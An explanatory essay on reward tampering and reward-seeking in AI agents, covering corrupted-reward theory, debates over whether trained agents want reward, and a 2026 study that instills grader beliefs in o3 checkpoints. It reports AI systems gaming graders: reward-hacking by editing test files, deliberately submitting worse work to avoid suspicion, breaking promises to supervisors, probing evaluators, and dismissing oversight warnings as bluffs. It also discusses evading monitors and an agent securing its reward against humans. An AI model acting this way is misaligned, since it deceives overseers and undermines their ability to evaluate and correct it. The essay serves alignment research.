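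The digit network could not read the label file, and an agent usually has to act before it sees the reward. This protects against a simple network learning to pursue the label or reward itself, but it protects less against an agent that can predict how its actions will score, because the agent can use that prediction in place of the missing signal.

### What a corrupt reward can teach

An agent with the right goal still has to find out what is good, and reward may be its only evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies this problem with two reward functions. The true reward of a state is $\dot{R}(s)$, and the agent observes

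$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

where $C_s$ describes how state $s$ distorts the reward. In one example a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The measure of success is regret in true reward, compared with a policy that knows the true reward and the distortion from the start.

According to the paper's no-free-lunch theorem, if any true reward and any distortion are possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half of the largest worst-case regret of any policy. The proof pairs every world with one in which the true reward is reversed but the recorded reward is the same. In the vault example, people in the first world want the diamond kept, and the record is right. In the second, people want the diamond gone, and the record is reversed. Guarding leads to a recorded reward of 1 in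 both, so the agent cannot tell them apart. If it guards on $n$ nights out of 100, it earns a true reward of $n$ in the first world and $100 - n$ in the second. The smaller of these is at most 50, while a policy that knew which world it was in would have earned 100.

Such extreme distortions are unlikely, so the paper adds assumptions that make the task easier. Some states are certainly safe, only a limited number of the others can be corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and many states have high true reward. The paper then compares an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, only two of them corrupt, each agent can lose an average of 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. The second agent has the right goal but cannot tell a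 corrupt state from a good one, so it settles on the observed reward that looks most promising.

The reward signal has no independent check in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Nothing contradicts a corrupt state that reports a high reward. Suppose there are two rooms, and at most one gives false reports. Each room reports only its own reward, which is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The true rewards could be as reported, both 0, or both 1. If instead each room reports the rewards of both rooms and the reports agree, the agent can trust them, because they could be false only if both rooms were corrupt.

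The paper proves a general version. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent that can reach every state can learn the true reward in finite time provided that, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can observe its reward from at least one safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than $2q$ states, so that a majority vote must be right.

With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough. Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if people deliver them while the agent is back in a laboratory where nothing distorts the signal. The robot could also ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless there is no corruption.

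The vault's hand check is a safe report in this sense, and varied sensors can supply the votes. But the limit on corrupt reports has to hold even when the agent itself tampers with the sensors, and an agent that can tamper with four of seven sensors controls the majority.

The theorem is also about what an agent can know. The paper then proves that average regret falls to zero, but only for the agent that maximizes expected true reward. An agent with goal C could work out the true reward from the same reports and still go back to the shower.

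When the agent has no second source of information about reward, the paper suggests limiting how hard it optimizes. A *quantilizing* agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06, because a few corrupt states make up only a small share of a large pool. Quantilizing would help less if tampering created many ways to get a high reward.

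### Near and distant causes of reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines what a capable agent would conclude about the source of its reward. The summary in The Conversation uses the magic box and camera from the first section. The agent has a distant explanation, that its reward depends on the number on the box, and a near one, that its reward depends on the number the camera records.

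The agent cannot tell from ordinary experience which explanation is right. If it starts out 99 per cent confident in the distant explanation, it is still 99 per cent confident after 1,000 steps on which the two numbers agree. The test with the sheet of paper rules out the distant explanation. The test takes little effort, so an agent that wants reward and considers both explanations plausible has good reason to try it.

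Designers could run the test first, during training, by holding up the paper and sending the agent the box's number by another route, as the hand check does in the vault. The result would rule out the camera explanation. But the explanation "reward follows whatever number arrives at the end of the route" would fit this result as it fit all the others, so the test would only replace one near cause with another that is closer to the reward.

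Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for people. After securing a high number, the agent would keep reducing the risk of losing it, for example by building defences around its camera, and it could always use more energy to do so. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* identifies six assumptions behind this conclusion and uses the conclusion to argue that the probability of such a catastrophe is above 35 per cent. One premise of the magic-box account is that the agent chooses its actions to maximize reward. The critics reject this premise for the systems that developers train in practice.

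### Reward as a cause of goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming the agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the vault, such an agent would choose an empty pedestal and a recorded 1 over a diamond and a recorded 0. Turner does not expect training to produce agents motivated mainly by reward.

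He argues from how the training works. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish, bins and how to grip things, but it does not create thoughts about reward. The robot may later learn that the button causes reinforcement. Knowing this does not by itself give the robot a motive to seize the button, because no earlier press has strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button. Similarly, nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to end up wanting blue walls.

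Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

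This agrees with the derivation above. Goals A and C do equally well when the reward is right, so training favours neither. Turner also argues that an agent has to act on thoughts about reward before training can strengthen them, so if it thinks about the diamond from the start, training can begin strengthening goal A earlier. An agent with goal A may then protect that goal. If it foresees that pressing the button would make it want presses instead of diamonds, it has a reason to avoid the button.

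When the reward is wrong, as on the dark nights with the cable, an agent that pursues reward scores higher than one that pursues the outcome. Turner accepts that a robot which hits the button while exploring would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects. This is sensible for a physical button, but harder to follow when the error is in a test suite or a grader's judgement, because the agent encounters these on every task.

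Turner also limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and he expects capable agents to acquire some weaker, secondary interest in reward. He had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward, so its own reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts that a robot would lack. He also concedes that a broad curriculum may strengthen reward-directed thinking, because that thinking is useful for both mazes and sonnets, while a skill specific to mazes is strengthened only in mazes.

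That concession matters for the remedy, because a broad curriculum is what designers create when they vary the environments.

### Goals close to reward

Mallen develops the opposite case. Redwood Research's article builds on a distinction by Carlsmith between systems that seek a high score for its own sake and systems that seek it as a means to something later. Together with the intended goal and ordinary proxy goals, this gives four kinds of agent. In the vault, with 20 recognizably frozen nights and a reliable hand check, they compare as follows:

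| What the agent wants | Score in training | If the morning check stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond in the vault | 100 | Keeps guarding |
| A picture of the diamond | 80 | Guards while the camera works |
| High reward tonight | 100 | Uncertain |
| Something later, for which it needs the designers' trust | 100 | Depends on what it wants |

Varying the camera removes the second agent and leaves the other three. The third agent wants reward, and its behavior is uncertain when no one records any, because it then has nothing to pursue. Mallen thinks it may behave as if it were still in training, in case it is.

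He expects training to naturally produce reward-seeking because it is a single, simple goal that applies in every context, and training may strengthen a widely useful pattern more often than a narrow one. The fourth agent must also reason that it should seek reward only as long as doing so serves its later aim. Training never requires the agent to act on that condition, so the rule might weaken or never form.

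But the same reasoning supports several neighbours of reward-seeking, which he calls *fitness-seekers*. An agent might want high reward over a whole episode, or it might care only about how strongly training reinforces its current action. The second quantity is the *return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an action can bring either 1 now or 1.05 one step later. The first agent waits for 1.05. The second takes the 1, since the later reward is worth only 0.945 to it. When training gives one undiscounted reward at the end of the episode, as in the vault, the two agents behave identically. A third kind wants influence over how the deployed system behaves, and would give up reward to get it. So goal C is itself a group of goals that the vault's training cannot separate.

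Mallen does not claim that fitness-seekers will certainly appear. He notes that inoculation prompting can help an AI with good motivations score nearly as well as a fitness-seeker. He also thinks an AI could have a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full reward. Since all of these AIs would score almost equally well in training, which kind emerges depends on what he calls "implicit priors".

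### What the data leave to the learner

Turner and Mallen therefore disagree more about *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, than about the data. The derivation shows that no choice of sensors can make training data favour goal A over goal C, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to acquire goal C.

For a narrow agent, the bias probably favours a goal other than reward. OpenAI's robot hand received positions and a target orientation, but no information about the training process. To pursue reward itself, the policy would have needed a concept of reward, which was of no use for turning a block.

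With enough tasks, a general concept of reward can take up less of a network's capacity than a separate goal for each task. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each specific goal takes 10 units of capacity and the general concept takes 500. The specific goals then take 200 units for 20 tasks, but 10,000 for 1,000 tasks. Højmark and colleagues similarly predict that more reinforcement learning will produce more reward-seeking, because following the grader scores well in many environments. The next section describes how they measured reward-seeking.

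But "do what the developers intend" is also a general concept that would cover all 1,000 tasks, and it might be about as simple as reward. Which of the two a network learns first could depend on its pretraining data, on whether its inputs show how the grader works, and on how often the grader's verdict differs from what the developers wanted. These differences can only favour reward, and they do so whenever the model can exploit them.

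Developers can still look for a difference outside training. Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wants reward in the current episode should accept if it believes the offer. Such a test can separate goals A and C because the result does not count toward the reward. If developers then train the AI to decline, declining becomes another way to earn reward, and the AI may learn to disbelieve the offer. For this reason, Mallen recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training, although a developer in a competitive race who keeps finding misaligned systems will be tempted to train on those checks.

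## Testing whether a trained language model follows its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran another test outside training, published by Højmark and colleagues in July 2026. The researchers changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the program, model or person whose judgement produces the reward or an evaluation score. They then checked whether the model followed the new belief even when this went against what users or developers wanted.

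They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition excludes systems that earn high reward without a concept of a grader, such as an agent in a racing game that drove in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. It applies to one kind of task at a time, because a model may think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

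### A toy grading task

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a model following a grader. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model, a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training (a checkpoint), reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

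A related post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, measures how often a model follows such a hint when it conflicts with a direct instruction. It compares an early and a late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning, which aimed only at capabilities, with the released o3, which also received safety training. The rates varied a good deal with the wording of the instruction, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two models.

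The model did not follow the hint when the researchers relabelled the reward as a cost or a loss, and it followed hints about a "score" or "grade" more often as training went on. Both results are evidence against the innocent explanation that the model assumes every odd detail in a prompt is there to be used. The late checkpoint also decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read.

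The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers had written that this would be misaligned and that they did not want it, so confusion about the instructions does not explain the behaviour either. Warning the model that a human would review its reasoning after any violation did not stop the behaviour completely. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

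The post advises interpreting these results cautiously. The model goes through nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, so the test partly measures which reading it tends to choose.

### Reasoning about graders in other models

Højmark and colleagues also collected examples from less artificial settings. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly to be trying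 to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Some reasoning about the grader never appears in writing. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is better evidence than monitoring alone that the representation affects what the model does.

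Counting written references to graders is a poor way to compare models. A model can act on a belief without writing it down, and in long reasoning it often considers so many possibilities that nobody can tell which one led to its action. On tasks designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints had nearly the same counts, writing about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aiming their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

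### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs with *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model generates thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers from an imaginary world in which some claim is true. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict these documents, much as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining.

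The test trains two copies of the same model on different documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in opposite styles.

The researchers used three choices of style: building a list in one line (a list comprehension) or with a loop, using double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. They chose these because neither option is more correct than the other. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so a model cannot simply copy another model's behaviour from the text.

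This kind of test could distinguish goal A from goal C in the vault. The designers could teach one copy of the agent that the morning check rewards a diamond and another that it rewards an empty pedestal, without ever having to reward an empty pedestal. An agent with goal A would guard the diamond either way, while an agent with goal C would guard it only if it believed the check rewards a diamond.

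The documents need to describe a second party with the opposite preference because a model can infer one party's preference from another's. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that European Union (EU) law requires list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law and began writing list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might learn that the grader rewards list comprehensions and assume that users like them too. If the documents also state that users prefer loops, the model has to choose between the grader's preference and the users'.

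For a style $f$, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the model uses $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The second term is how often it uses $f$ when it believes the reverse. If the copy in the first case uses list comprehensions in 90 per cent of its answers and the copy in the second uses them in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour.

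The researchers convert each rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before averaging over styles and tasks. The gap in the example is about 3.6 in log-odds. The conversion helps with styles that a model almost always or almost never uses, because their percentages have little room to move.

### Why the prompt is a poor place for the belief

Højmark and colleagues avoid stating the grader's preference in the prompt, even though it would be much less work, because the claims are false and often implausible. A model has little reason to believe a prompt in which OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks. It may also recognize the conflict as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

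They still tried stating the preferences in the prompt. This method worked on models they had explicitly instructed to favour one party, and it detected a tendency to follow the grader in both o3 checkpoints. But it did not show the tendency growing during training. When the preferences were in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership barely changed.

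The researchers consider this a failure of the prompt method, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training. They concede that flat or falling results would also fit the simpler explanation that reward-seeking did not increase. Their preference for the document method therefore depends on independent evidence that it works.

Results from a newer model, gpt-5.5, show more clearly that the prompt can change the outcome. When the preferences were in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. After the researchers added a short label suggesting that the task concerned a "subtle bug", it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. One gpt-5.5 transcript includes speculation that the stated preference might be a trap.

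### Models with known targets

To check the document method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points in its use of list comprehensions.

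On three other sets of coding tasks, the method still identified the targets of the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its target less thoroughly than the others. When the researchers asked it directly, it named users as its target 82 per cent of the time, while the other two named theirs 99 and 94 per cent.

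Training the model to please users moved the measure towards users on all four sets of tasks. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in one model than for deciding which party has the most influence over it. Differences between the invented documents could also make one party more persuasive, but they would not explain a change between checkpoints tested on the same documents.

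These three models learned from a fairly small set of examples, which may have given them only a superficial preference. For a more demanding test, Redwood Research supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned through reinforcement learning to reward-hack, passing coding tests by editing the test files. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour, in percentage points, for list comprehensions on short Python tasks.

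| Model | Original | Trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b was more prone to reward hacking, which fits the larger change. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the result also suggests that the models had learned something more general than one trick. The other two styles showed the same trend on these tasks, and the gaps were usually larger on the other sets of tasks too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on one set, where it almost never wrote code that catches errors, whatever it believed about the grader.

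### Fourteen coding evaluations

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, taken before any safety training. They needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, for a total of 144. The pairs included an invented EU law as a control, because it should matter little to a model writing code.

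The researchers tested these models on 14 coding evaluations. Ten involved a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or switch off a monitor, but they scored only the style of the code. They thought ambiguous situations might prompt more reasoning about graders than routine programming would.

On average, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew between the first and last checkpoints. The estimated probability of an increase was above 0.999 for each. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more sensitive to all parties' preferences.

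The trend was uneven across tasks. In 27 of the 42 comparisons (14 evaluations with each of three opponents), the probability of an increase was above 0.95. On one set of ethical dilemmas, the probability of an increase for the grader relative to users was 0.17, which suggests a decrease. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the results vary. Some tasks may elicit less reward-seeking or be less likely to remind the model of the documents.

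The late checkpoint brought up the documents more often. On the ten dilemma tasks, it mentioned a party and its preferred style in about 11 per cent of the longest fifth of its reasoning texts, compared with 1 per cent for the early checkpoint. Both checkpoints could name the grader's preference when asked directly, so they differed in how often they recalled it during a task.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew against each opponent, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers on each dilemma task, and none on several, so better recall may explain part of the increase. The researchers also did not test the grader against a party more closely connected with programming, such as Python's official style guide. A model that has learned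 to reason more about code might treat any such party as more relevant.

### Keeping a promise

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to complete a coding task that required a certain editing tool. It could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could not both keep the promise and finish the task.

The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each copy broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

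| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it learned from any documents. Its behaviour therefore hardly changed when it learned that the grader rewards completion and the leadership demands honesty. It changed a lot when the checkpoint learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, possibly because they drew attention to honesty and promises in general.

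In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint cited the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a serious failure. It then reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it admitted defeat. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a second task, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to regulators. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. This makes it less likely that the result came from something specific to the promise task, although the documents described situations much like it.

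### The argument against wider training

Højmark and colleagues object to wider training because a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well in the new situations too. In their introduction they call wider training insufficient, but in their fuller discussion they say only that it "may fail".

The experiments do not test this argument about training, because the researchers did not compare a model trained in a few environments with one trained in many. They found that one model followed its grader more closely later in a single training run, and that two models did so after learning to reward-hack. The reward-hacking models had a faulty reward, which can favour reward-seeking for reasons unrelated to the variety of environments. The study also does not report how often the graders in o3's training were wrong.

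Researchers could test this more directly by giving two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning, with correct rewards, but training one on a much wider range of tasks. The copy with more varied training should have a larger gap than the other if variety made reward-seeking more likely, and about the same gap if variety only failed to remove it.

Experiments on safety training give the argument some support. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They suspect that safety training may teach such a model where honesty earns reward without changing what it pursues. Anthropic's finding that more diverse safety training helped is compatible with this explanation, since a model that expected grading in more situations would also behave better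 in more of them.

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures for promises do not describe the model OpenAI released. On the toy task, released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. One of the researchers would bet that released o3 often avoids following the hint because it recognizes an alignment test, but has not checked this on the toy task.

### How firmly models hold the invented beliefs

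The measurement works only if a model acts on the invented facts as though they were true. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt and found one such answer, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. This is encouraging, but searching written reasoning cannot reveal doubts that a model leaves out. More capable models might realize that someone had altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

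A belief can also have no effect because the model does not think of it. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour. So if the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the documents may not have worked. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers suspect that models are less likely to recall the beliefs in longer, more complex work.

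*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their training environments. This resembles inoculation prompting, but puts the permission to reward-hack in the model's beliefs instead of its prompts. The documents were meant to protect the model from emergent misalignment when it learned to reward-hack, but they did not.

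The result does not contradict Højmark and colleagues' findings, because a belief might guide a choice between coding styles without changing what a model learns from later training. The recipes also differed. *Shallow Beliefs* mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text and put a marker in front of each document. Højmark and colleagues left out both measures because these make a model less likely to recall the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues have published their documents, so other groups can check the original results on open models.

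### Reward for its own sake or for something else

Fine-tuning on documents cannot show whether a model wants its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something later, because both kinds of model will be honest if they expect the grader to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both kinds.

In the discussion below *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that the toy task helps distinguish models that just want reward in the current episode from models with a long-term plan. Following the hint openly reveals misalignment for a trivial gain, which a model with a long-term plan would avoid, so a model that follows it is probably the first kind.

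One of the researchers disagrees. The late checkpoint often persuades itself that nobody will catch it or that the developers intended the behaviour, so it may not think that following the hint reveals anything. A scheming model might also correctly judge that developers rarely respond to such minor misbehaviour by retraining it heavily enough to change its goals. And if seeking reward had served a long-term goal throughout training, the model could have come to do it out of habit, without thinking about that goal.

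The researcher doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, because it could not carry out long tasks. Developers might see a model grab reward in a toy task and wrongly conclude that it has no further aims. An honest test would be the usual way to check, but almost any question about reward makes this model reason at length about what the testers want it to think.
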